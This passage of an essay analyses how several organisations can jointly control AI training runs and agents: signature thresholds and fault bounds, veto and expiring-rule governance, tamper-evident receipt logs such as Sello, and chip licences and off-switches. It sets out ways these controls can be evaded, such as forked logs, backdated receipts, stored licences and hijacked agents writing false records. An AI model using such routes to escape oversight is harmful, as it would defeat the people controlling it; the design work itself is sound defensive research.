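All these figures come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the thefts are independent. Suppose instead that all five organisations keep their keys with the same cloud company, and that each year there is a 1% chance of an intruder taking all five organisations' keys at once, while each organisation's total risk is still 5%. An auditor who examined the organisations one at a time would notice no difference. Yet the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1% under a 3-of-5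 rule, and from 0.00003% to 1% under a 5-of-5 rule, so requiring two more signatures now barely reduces the risk.

In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why failures come in clusters. A faulty software update can disable many machines on the same day. A flaw in one type of secure chip exposes every service that relies on that chip. They add that in systems run by parties who distrust one another, a member's trustworthiness can change with the geopolitical situation. If A and B are companies in the same country, its government might obtain both signatures with one order.

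If one supplier serves c of the n organisations, k must be greater than c, or a break-in at the supplier is enough to forge a command. It must also be no greater than n − c, or an outage at the supplier is enough to block a command. With five organisations, only k = 3 meets both conditions if the supplier serves two of them, and no value of k does if it serves three.

Independence therefore takes deliberate work. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), a design for keeping a service running when some of its machines misbehave, recommends that each machine run different software and a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. Even this may not be enough. A 2020 blog commentary on the paper, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, points out that programmers who work separately tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult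 places.

### Two valid commands that contradict each other

Members can also cause trouble using their own genuine keys. Suppose A, B and C sign version 8 of the rules with a limit of 2,000 chips, while C, D and E sign a different version 8 with a limit of 1,000. Both documents have three valid signatures, so a single receiver would install whichever arrived first and reject the other as out of date. But if the organisations run two data centres, the centres could install different ones, and each side could later produce a properly signed document to support its case.

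If k of n members must sign each command, two conflicting commands carry at least 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n members must have signed both. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that is at least one member, such as C if A, B and C signed one command and C, D and E signed the other. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it is at least three, so the rule withstands two dishonest members. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the two groups need not overlap, so A and B could sign one command and C and D a conflicting one without anyone acting dishonestly. The calculation assumes that honest members never sign two conflicting commands, so each member has to check its own records before it signs.

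A high threshold protects against contradiction but makes the system easier to block. Let f be the number of members that may be faulty, meaning that they might stay silent, sign contradictory commands or do anything else. The system needs to satisfy two conditions:

1. To stay available, it must manage without the f faulty members, so k ≤ n − f.
2. To stay consistent, any two groups of k must share at least one honest member, so 2k − n ≥ f + 1.

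Substituting the largest permitted k into the second condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. Four members can tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. Five members can still tolerate only one, with k = 4.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport first proved this bound in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), for computers that must agree on one another's readings by exchanging messages. They illustrate it with three computers, A, B and C, with C faulty. C reports the value 1 to A and 2 to B, and makes each appear faulty to the other. A can't tell whether B or C is faulty, and B can't tell whether A or C is, so they record different values. The proof holds for any number of further rounds of messages.

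Signatures let A and B catch C's lie by comparing its two signed statements. Pease and colleagues showed that the limit disappears if nobody can forge or alter another's message, but they also assumed that messages arrive with negligible delay. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved that when the delays have no limit known in advance, the system needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures. With three members and k = 2, A and C can approve one command while B's messages are delayed, and B and C can approve the opposite one while A's messages are delayed. When A and B later compare C's signatures, they can prove that C cheated, but both commands have already taken effect.

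The organisations could set a deadline and treat anyone who misses it as faulty. Castro and Liskov warn against relying on this, because an attacker can delay an honest member's messages until the others exclude it. Delaying messages is usually easier than breaking into the member's systems.

The requirement is less strict when one trustworthy receiver puts the commands in order. The organisations then need only prevent f faulty members from forging a command (k > f) or blocking one (k ≤ n − f). This takes 2f + 1 members, so a 3-of-5 rule can tolerate two faulty ones. However, the organisations depend completely on the receiver. If they replace it with several machines that must agree, the stricter bound applies to those machines.

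The bound also understates the value of a fifth member, because it reflects only the number of faults a system is certain to survive. Frank and colleagues calculated the probabilities for independent members that each have a 1% chance of failing. Four members that require three votes avoid contradiction with probability 99.94%, while five that require four votes do so with probability 99.9990%. The probability that the group can act falls only slightly, from 99.94% to 99.90%.

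### Vetoes, supermajorities and expiring rules

The analysis so far has assumed that all but a few dishonest signers want the same thing. States that share control of AI chips may honestly disagree, and then the threshold decides who gets their way. An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, works through the options for chips that enforce an internationally agreed set of rules. The appendix argues from incentives, and nobody has tried such an arrangement.

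In the basic scheme, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new set of rules, so each has a veto. The rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months. If the approvers fail to agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.

Unanimity makes it hard to use the rules against any one approver, but it also means the approver least worried about a risk decides whether to restrict it. Adding approvers makes this worse, because the least worried member of a larger group is likely to be even less worried. It also makes negotiations take longer. Smaller states might not join without a say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states act together as one approver.

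The alternative is a supermajority, in which k of n votes are enough and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to refuse this unless they have enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise the other states could slow down a type of chip that only one state uses, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed for a veto as n − k, but it is n − k + 1. Under a 4-of-5 rule with one vote each, four states can approve a change even if the fifth objects, so a veto takes two votes. One advantage of this system is that the others can restrain a state that is becoming too powerful. States might accept a supermajority for that reason if they didn't know which of them would be restrained.

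Rules expire so that nobody can keep using old ones by declining to install an update. But if the approvers can't agree on replacements before the rules expire, every chip locks down. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could therefore disable everyone else's by refusing to sign anything. Extensions are meant to prevent this, and in the simplest version one approver's signature is enough to extend the current rules.

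That creates the opposite danger. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules, and then one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. The result is again two valid but contradictory commands. If the new rules need all n signatures and an extension needs m, then m approvers must sign both, so when m = 1 a single dishonest approver can create the contradiction.

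Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which the approvers could combine:

- **More signatures for an extension.** With five approvers and m = 3, three would have to cheat, and three would have to refuse an extension to cause a lockdown. With only three approvers and m = 2, two could threaten a lockdown to extract concessions from the third.
- **Remote checks.** Chips could prove which version of the rules they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.
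- **Signing devices that refuse to contradict themselves.** Each approver's key would sit in a protected device that numbers everything it signs and won't approve two sets of rules for the same period. How to build this remains an open research question.

A minimum set of rules could make a deadlock less harmful. When the current rules expired, chips would fall back to a restricted mode that still allowed small computations, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no later vote could take those uses away. States might then be more willing to accept being outvoted, although major states would probably not accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. The fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that nobody could repair a security flaw in a permanent fallback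 without the cooperation of the chips' users.

*Technical Options* also allows an update to change who approves later updates and how many signatures they need. If starting a workload takes four signatures but changing the rules takes three, three members can lower the starting threshold to three and then start the workload. A change to any threshold should therefore need at least as many signatures as the highest threshold it could affect.

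### Whether stopping should need fewer signatures

Suppose that at three in the morning each organisation has a 30% chance of answering an urgent stop request within ten minutes. A stop then has an 83% chance of getting through in that time if it needs one signature, 47% if it needs two and 16% if it needs three. If the danger is serious and an unnecessary stop wastes only a few hours of computing, one signature looks like the right number.

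But a stop that needs only one signature gives every member a veto. Under a 3-of-5 rule for starting, no single organisation can prevent a training run, but any of them could stop it a minute later. E could then threaten to halt every run until the others give it a larger share of the chips. A thief would also be more likely to gain the power to stop the system. With the figures used earlier, the chance each year of a thief getting enough keys is 23% if a stop needs one signature, compared with 2.3% if it needs two.

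Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome such a veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, it might be reasonable to require every major party's consent before development continues. They think the veto is more feasible if it covers only chips used for research, not those that run existing services. The same distinction would suit the data centre. Pausing a training run mainly wastes time, but switching off a system that a hospital relies on could hurt people, so stopping a running service should probably require more signatures.

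The organisations could also let one member stop the system briefly and require more signatures to keep it stopped. For example, any member might be able to pause a run for 24 hours once a month, with three signatures needed to extend the pause. E could then waste one day a month but couldn't use a long stoppage to force concessions from the others. If each of the other four has a 90% chance of answering within the day, there is a 99.6% chance that at least two will answer, which is enough to extend the pause if they agree with E. However, a majority that is wrong about the danger can restart the system the next day.

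Different thresholds for starting and stopping also make contradictory commands normal. A, B and C can sign a start while D signs a stop, and both commands are valid even though nobody signed both. The receiver therefore needs a fixed rule that a stop overrides any start signed before it. To enforce this, the receiver can issue a new number after each stop and accept only start commands that include it. Otherwise A, B and C could sign a spare start in advance and use it to cancel D's stop immediately, without looking at the situation again.

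## Security analysis of what a notary's record proves

Under a 3-of-5 rule, A, B and D can validly start a training run that C and E know nothing about. C and E need a record to learn of the run, and they learn of it in time to object only if someone writes the record before the machine acts.

### Before the machine acts, or after

The organisations could send every signed command to an outside log first, and program the receiver to refuse any command that arrives without the log's signed receipt. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, has published a design for such logs, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which describes registration as "akin to a notarization procedure". The log's operator checks the signature, applies its own admission policy, records the statement and issues a receipt. The document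 advises recipients not to accept a statement if they can't find a receipt for it from a log they trust. If the receiver follows that advice, A, B and D can't start a run without leaving an entry that C and E can read.

The entry alone doesn't give C and E a chance to object. If the other three log a command at 2:00 a.m. and the receiver obeys at 2:01, C and E may not see the entry until hours after the command has run. To give them time to object, the receiver would have to wait after the entry appears, perhaps a day for a rule change.

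A receipt written after an action cannot prevent that action. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across organisations, four layers can block a request, but the record-keeping layer "blocks nothing" and only helps people trace an action later. The advantage of a later receipt is that it can include the outcome. An entry made beforehand can prove at most, for example, that someone ordered a run on 2,000 chips, not whether the run started, failed or used 3,000 chips.

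For start commands and rule changes, the data centre needs a record of both the order and the outcome. An order without an outcome suggests a fault or a hidden result, while an outcome without an order means the data centre obeyed a command it should have refused. For a stop command, waiting for a log entry could be dangerous, so the data centre should act first and make the entry afterwards.

### A log with four entries

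Both kinds of record need a log that its operator can't alter without being detected. Transparency logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which condenses all the entries into a single hash, called the root. Suppose the log contains a start command, a rule change, a stop command and a second start command. The operator hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, which it signs.

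```
             root
           /      \
        h12        h34
       /   \      /   \
     h1     h2  h3     h4
   start  rule  stop  start
         change
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If D wants to prove that the log contains its stop command, the operator gives D the entry's position and two hashes, h4 and h12. D hashes its own copy of the command to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the stop command is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that leads to the same root. D doesn't need to see the other entries. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

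A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing the old ones. Suppose B saved the root, h12, when the log had only two entries. The operator now gives B h34, and B combines it with h12 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered the rule change, the hash covering the first two entries would differ from h12, and B's result would not match the new root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a companion standard that fixes the format of these proofs, gives an example in which six hashes cover a log's growth from 20 entries to 104.

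They also recommend leaving the root out of the receipt. The software that checks an inclusion proof then has to compute the root from the entry before it can verify the operator's signature. If the receipt included the root, a carelessly written program might verify the signature on a root unrelated to the entry.

Neither proof detects an operator that keeps two logs. The operator could show B a log that contains D's stop command, and C a log with a harmless entry in the same place. Both versions pass every check until B and C compare roots. Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a correct consistency proof between the two. If B and C both insist on the same witness's signature, the operator can't maintain two versions without that witness's help. If they accept signatures from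 any three of five witnesses, the overlap calculated in the previous section means at least one witness must have signed both versions.

Organisations A to E could act as the witnesses, since each has a reason to catch the others cheating. A witness checks only the log's history, so it would still sign a root that covers a forged command.

### Sello, a receipt from the other side

A log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it matters who writes them. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that an AI agent calls signs the receipt. The company that runs an agent, called the operator, usually collects records from inside the agent's own software, where anyone who hijacks the agent also controls the code that writes them. The operator can also rewrite the records before they reach the owner, on whose behalf the agent acts. The service receives the request directly and is separate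 from the parties with a motive to misreport it.

Figuera assumes a strong attacker, who controls the agent as well as the operator's computers and network, can read the whole public log, and can submit anything to it. The attacker does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and at least one service that the agent calls is honest. Sello is meant to have four properties under these conditions:

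1. The receiving service signs the receipt with its own key, to which the agent and its operator have no access.
2. The service encrypts the contents so that only the owner can read them.
3. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in an append-only log with witness signatures.
4. The owner finds, checks and decrypts the receipts without relying on the agent or its operator.

Figuera argues that the properties depend on one another. Publishing receipts without encryption would expose the owner's business, and without a public log the owner would have to trust whoever stored the receipts, even if they were encrypted.

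Suppose B owns a purchasing agent that another company operates, and the agent orders chips from a supplier. The agent presents a token, a signed permission containing B's public encryption key. The supplier checks the token and accepts or refuses the order. It then writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time. The supplier encrypts the receipt with B's key, signs it and sends it to the log. The cryptography takes about half a millisecond. To see what its agent has done, B hashes its copy of the token and retrieves from the log every receipt that carries this hash. For each receipt, B checks the inclusion proof, looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

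The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so B can check a copy it already has but can't recover one it has never seen. Outsiders can't read the request either, but they can see which service signed each receipt. Anyone who obtains the token can also find all the receipts issued under it.

Figuera considers the encryption key inside the token to be Sello's central new mechanism. If the agent supplied the key separately, a hijacked agent could substitute the attacker's key, and B could not read its own receipts. The token's signature prevents this only if the token issuer is honest. Figuera's list of assumptions omits the issuer, and an operator that issued tokens could put its own key in them.

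His comparison with seven other projects also needs some caution, because it shows none of them with receiver-side signing, yet he describes one, Signet, as letting the server that receives an agent's request sign the response with its own key. The combination of all four properties may still be new.

In the data centre, the receiver can act as this kind of witness to the commands that A to E send, but not to its own conduct.

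### Whose clock decides

Suppose a thief copies the receiver's signing key on 10 March, and the organisations revoke the key on 12 March. They still want to rely on receipts the receiver signed in earlier months. On 20 March the thief signs a receipt dated 3 March for a rule change that never happened, and submits it to the log. If the organisations go by the date in the receipt, they accept it, because 3 March is before the revocation. Under Figuera's rule they go by the time the log added the entry, so they reject it, because 20 March is after the revocation.

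| Receipt | Date inside it | Date of log entry | Judged by its own date | Judged by the log's date | Judged by the log's date, revocation moved back to 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5 March | 5 March | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Genuine | 11 March | 11 March | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Forged | 3 March | 11 March | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Forged | 3 March | 20 March | Accept | Reject | Reject |

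The third row shows the rule's weakness, as Figuera acknowledges. A forged receipt logged between the theft and the revocation gets a valid log date. The organisations can fix this by backdating the revocation to the day of the theft, if they can establish when that was. Entrust's *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated* (2023) describes industry rules that let the issuer of a software-signing certificate backdate a revocation in this way. However, backdating makes genuine receipts from those two days fail too. A genuine receipt also fails if its log entry arrives late, which can happen in Sello because services may submit receipts in the background.

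Figuera writes that, to his knowledge, no current transparency log or receipt protocol for AI agents ties revocation to the log's time. The principle is at least 25 years old. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (RFC 3161; Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a timestamp authority that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. An appendix applies the same rule as Figuera's, using the authority's time instead of the log's. To check an old signature, the verifier confirms that any revocation of the signer's certificate came after that time.

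Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, is a closer precedent because it uses a log. According to Sigstore, its signing certificates expire after ten minutes, so nearly every certificate has expired by the time anybody checks it. Sigstore's *Timestamps* says the verifier therefore checks whether the signature's log entry, or a timestamp from an outside authority, falls within those ten minutes. This tests for expiry, not revocation, but it already uses the log's clock to determine whether a signature is valid. Figuera's contribution is to apply a known rule to revoked keys in receipts for AI agents.

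The same documentation shows that the operator of Sello's log may be able to backdate an entry, even if a thief can't. Sello's first version uses Sigstore's public log, Rekor, as its reference log. In version 1 of Rekor, an entry's time comes from the log's internal clock and is stored outside the Merkle tree, so the operator could change it without invalidating any proof.

Version 2 of Rekor no longer issues signed times, so its users get them from a separate timestamp authority, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes software that refuses to sign to version 2 without a timestamp authority. Version 2 also dropped the search index and the entry type for Sello's signature format, so Sello would need changes to use it. Sello doesn't need to switch immediately, because version 1 will remain the default for the foreseeable future, according to Sigstore's *rekor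 evolution*.

The five organisations could get a timestamp from an outside authority and include it in the log entry, where the tree protects it. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature instead of the document, because a timestamp on the document doesn't show when anyone signed it. Even then, the timestamp gives only the latest date on which A could have signed. A could have signed in January and first presented the signature in March.

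Someone also has to monitor the authority's clock. The code-signing rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, require timestamp authorities to record major clock changes and any attempt to delete their logs, and to show these records to an auditor.

### Records that are missing

The tree, witnesses and timestamps protect only entries that exist, and no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that every event has an entry.

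An agent that avoids all participating services leaves no Sello receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it was idle or active elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could emit a regular signal whether or not the agent called them, so that a gap would be evidence of tampering. Because the operator could intercept those signals, Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner. Even an unbroken series of signals would not show what the agent did with services outside the selected group.

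A service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera proposes looking for corroboration as a defence. A real purchase might also produce receipts from a bank and a courier, so a supplier's receipt without them would look suspicious. He doesn't present this as a cryptographic guarantee, and it can't help with an action that involves only one service.

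A dishonest service can also sign an old event again so that it looks like two events. Figuera's rule is to count receipts as one event if their details match and their times fall within the same second. An owner who follows this rule would also count two genuine, identical orders as one if they were placed within the same second.

The log can also cause gaps. If B asks for its agent's receipts and the operator returns ten of the twenty that exist, all ten pass every check. The operator may be dishonest, its search index may be incomplete, or B may have asked the wrong log. Figuera describes three remedies, but Sello's first version includes none of them.

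The log's operator could sign each answer with a statement that the answer contains every matching entry up to a given log size. The operator could still omit an entry, but if that entry turns up later with an inclusion proof, B can show that the statement was false.

B could instead download the whole log and search it. According to Figuera, this takes a lot of resources, and for a public log with many users it does. But a log with 50 start commands a year is tiny, so A to E should each keep a full copy. Each can confirm that its copy has no gaps by recomputing the root and comparing it with the one the witnesses signed.

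The third remedy is to send every receipt to several independent logs and query all of them. One honest log is then enough to expose an omission by the others, provided the service sent it the receipt.

None of these remedies recovers an event that was never logged. For that, Zhao and colleagues require a second record that every relevant action must reach and that the agent does not write. In their example, an invented firm says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. An auditor compares the agent's own log with the approvals held by an authorisation server and the deliveries recorded by the mail gateway.

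For one email, the gateway, agent and server records all agree. For another, the gateway recorded a delivery and the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim about the whole month. For a third email, the server's log for the relevant hour is lost, so the auditor can't tell whether the email complied. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records covered every email and that every email complied. Zhao and colleagues prove, within a formal model, that confirmation is impossible without such an independent record.

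Suppose the five organisations want to confirm that every training run in March had three approvals. The command log isn't enough, because it omits any run that someone started by hand. An electricity meter outside the receiver's control could serve as the second record. If it registered 40 hours of heavy load and the log accounted for only 30, somebody would have to explain the other ten. A small run might still be indistinguishable from normal variation in electricity use.

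### When each side signs its own account

In the marketplace described earlier, each organisation runs its own agents, so no single receiver can write the record. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign its own log segment. These segments are a way to join the separate accounts when something has gone wrong.

Suppose B's segment records an order for 10 chips, E's segment records the same order as 100, and both signatures verify. The shared log shows the conflict and prevents either party from secretly changing its record, but it doesn't show which record is correct. A Sello receipt would have contained only E's account, so a false figure might have gone unnoticed unless B kept its own records. Separate segments are most useful when the parties have opposing interests, as buyers and sellers usually do. If two sellers fix prices together, their segments may match even though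 both are false.

Alternatively, both parties could sign the same record, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes for interactions between agents. Once B has signed for 100 chips, it can't credibly claim to have ordered 10. But B might refuse to sign after the chips arrive, leaving E without a joint record when it needs one. A segment signed by E alone would at least preserve E's account.

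In the simplest version of *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, one operator stores the records in a chain, with each record linked by hash to the one before. Alternatively, f + 1 of n operators could approve each addition, which takes longer, or independent monitors could check a public log. A fourth option is to publish the chain's latest hash on a public blockchain at intervals.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has each receiving organisation keep and sign its own log. The entries form a hash chain, but an organisation with the signing key can rewrite an entry and rebuild everything after it. Zhao and colleagues therefore require another party to hold a checkpoint, a saved state of the log that an auditor can check the current version against.

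### A common format for receipts

Organisations that use different logs need a shared format to check one another's receipts. The two IETF documents on registration and proofs, RFC 9943 and RFC 9942, provide one. They come from the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) effort and became Proposed Standards in June 2026, so they have more standing than the industrial-control drafts discussed earlier, which were individual submissions.

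SCITT's designers intended it for software. A company signs a statement about a program, a log registers it, and a customer checks the receipt before installing the program. The log does not interpret the statement's content, so the statement could also be about a command to an AI system. Figuera found no draft from the SCITT working group that applies the format to AI agents' use of tools.

Each SCITT statement has one signer, so A, B and D would register separate approvals that refer to the same command. The format has no k-of-n rule, so the receiver would have to count the approvals. SCITT also requires the log to record its own admission policy and list of trusted keys as entries. This would suit the data centre well, because an auditor could later establish which rules applied when a command entered the log.

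Registration proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the order of entries may differ from the order of signing. If D signs a stop command and A, B and C later sign a start command, the log could still list the start command first. The receiver therefore still needs the number it issues after each stop, described in the previous section, to reject outdated start commands.

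Receipts can also reveal information about other entries in the log. Steele and colleagues point out that some proofs include the number of entries. If a log held only breach notices, each receipt would reveal how many came before it. A separate log for stop commands would likewise reveal the number of earlier stops, which is a reason to put all three kinds of command in one log.

If the log's own signing key is stolen, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. Any genuine commands registered after that point would disappear from the official log, and A to E could restore them only from their own copies.

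## Design studies of what happens when authorisation does not arrive

Suppose a data centre is due to receive a message every day confirming that a training run may continue, and one day the message doesn't come. The organisations may have decided to end the run, a digger may have cut the cable, or the site's own staff may be blocking the message. These cases look the same at the receiving end. Signatures don't help, because a signature can prove that a stop command is genuine only if the command arrives. The organisations therefore have to decide in advance what should happen when no message arrives.

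Designers of AI chips want the machine to halt eventually if authorisation does not arrive, while designers of industrial control systems want the machine to keep running but block new commands.

### A chip that stops unless someone renews its licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) considers a chip whose owner doesn't want it stopped. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's design therefore makes the chip depend on a licence, a signed permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it, so the chip halts if its owner blocks all messages.

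The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block works independently:

1. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry.
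4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The part that a block controls can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right, because one faulty part is enough to spoil the whole computation. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

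Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimate is based on published circuit designs, not measurements of a finished chip. He acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that faulty ones could stop legitimate work.

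The basic design has a single authoriser, but Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing. A threshold signature would suit such small circuits, since each block would have only one signature to check. However, the FROST protocol described earlier doesn't produce the type of signature that his main design uses, so the five organisations would need a different protocol. They would also have to guard the signing key closely, because the matching public key can't be changed once the chip is made. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, even identifies governing authority with control of the licence-signing key.

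### From firmware to silicon

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, earlier proposed a simpler version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip accepts only a licence number higher than any it has already used. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He thought a proof of concept might take three months, but warned that an attacker with the right equipment could probably defeat the firmware on an individual chip.

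This approach is known as offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of a chip. That product shows that licensing works on ordinary commercial hardware, but it is weaker evidence that the lock would withstand an owner with a laboratory and a strong motive to break it.

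Off-switches inside the chip are much further from use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He gives joint cryptographic approval of training runs a lower rating, speculative, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer among the open questions. He cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a large share of the world's computing power would meanwhile remain on older chips without such controls.

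The US bill closest to this subject would not require licences either. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips, mainly by verifying where they are. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House in June, says that nothing in it directs the government to require a "kill switch", and it exempts chips inside the United States. In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called even the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsored the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

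### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence lasts for time L and is renewed at intervals of r, with each new licence replacing the old one. The chip has L left to run just after a renewal and L − r just before the next. If the organisations decide to withdraw permission and stop renewing, the chip therefore halts between L − r and L after the decision, depending on when in the renewal cycle they make it.

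A broken link has the same effect. The chip keeps running for between L − r and L, but the organisations can count on only L − r because nobody can choose when a link breaks.

Suppose a licence lasts 72 hours and the organisations renew it every day at noon. Monday's licence expires at noon on Thursday. If the organisations decide to withdraw permission just after Monday's renewal, the run continues for almost 72 hours, but if they decide just before Tuesday's renewal, it continues for 48 hours. If the cable breaks just before Tuesday's renewal, engineers have 48 hours to repair it before the licence expires.

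| Licence length (L) | Time between renewals (r) | Withdrawal takes effect after | Outage the chip is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 to 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 49 hours | 1 hour | 48 to 49 hours | 48 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes |

The first two rows tolerate the same 48-hour outage, but hourly renewal cuts the slowest withdrawal from 72 hours to 49. Renewing every ten minutes would cut it to 48 hours and 10 minutes, but no schedule can cut it below the length of the outage. To be certain of surviving an outage of length T, a licence renewed at interval r must last at least T + r, and withdrawal can then take just as long. The organisations therefore can't both survive a two-day outage and be sure of halting a disconnected chip within an hour.

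The organisations can, however, shorten the outage that a licence has to cover. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backed by emergency routes such as satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices. If a courier could always deliver a licence within 12 hours, they could renew hourly and make licences last 13 hours instead of 49.

Frequent renewal also has drawbacks. Daily renewal means 365 decisions a year and hourly renewal means 8,760, each needing three signatures under a 3-of-5 rule. Nobody will review a training run 24 times a day, so each organisation would probably have a server sign automatically until staff intervened. A withdrawal would then begin only when somebody noticed a problem and switched the servers off. The system could also need a large number of signatures. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, so a run on 2,000 chips would involve two million blocks,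 each needing a licence for its own nonce.

Daily renewal gives people time to check evidence before they sign. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests issuing new licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips followed the rules. In the data centre, B could compare the command log with the electricity meter each morning and refuse to sign if the two did not match. With 72-hour licences, the organisations could miss two renewals while they investigated, as long as the third arrived on time.

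### Permission that outlasts the licence

The formula assumes that permission runs out with time. In Petrie's off-switch, it runs out with use, and each new licence adds to the remaining allowance instead of replacing it. If each daily licence covers 24 hours of work at full speed, a chip that sits idle for ten days but accepts every licence saves up 240 hours. If the organisations then withdraw permission, the chip can still run at full speed for ten days.

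A limit on the allowance would prevent this, but it would still limit work, not running time, so a chip with 72 hours of full-speed work left could run for six days at half speed. This may be acceptable for a training run, where the organisations mainly want to limit how much computing the model receives, but it is less acceptable for a service that is already causing harm.

A licence with an expiry date would solve the problem if the chip had a clock that its owner couldn't set back. *Technical Options* lists accurate timekeeping among its design requirements. Counting clock cycles, as in Petrie's firmware version, comes closer to measuring time than counting operations does, because a chip's clock normally keeps running while the chip waits for work. But if the owner slowed the clock, the licence would last longer.

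Stored licences cause a similar delay. The firmware version ideally lets a chip hold several, so that it can keep working while it waits for the next. Each spare adds its full duration to the time a withdrawal takes. A chip with a weekly licence and three spares could run for up to four weeks after the organisations stopped signing. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when the chip provides signed evidence that it has used the old ones.

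Limited memory can also force licences to be long. The firmware version might record used licences in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and blew one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

A power cut has the opposite effect. In the off-switch design, it erases the allowance, and the chip needs a licence for a new nonce before it can work again. If a storm brings down both the power and the network, the chips will not restart when the power returns, however long their licences were. The firmware version loses only what remained of the current licence and can restart with a stored one. The organisations therefore have to choose between letting chips recover from a power cut on their own and preventing them from storing licences for later use.

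### Refusing commands without stopping the process

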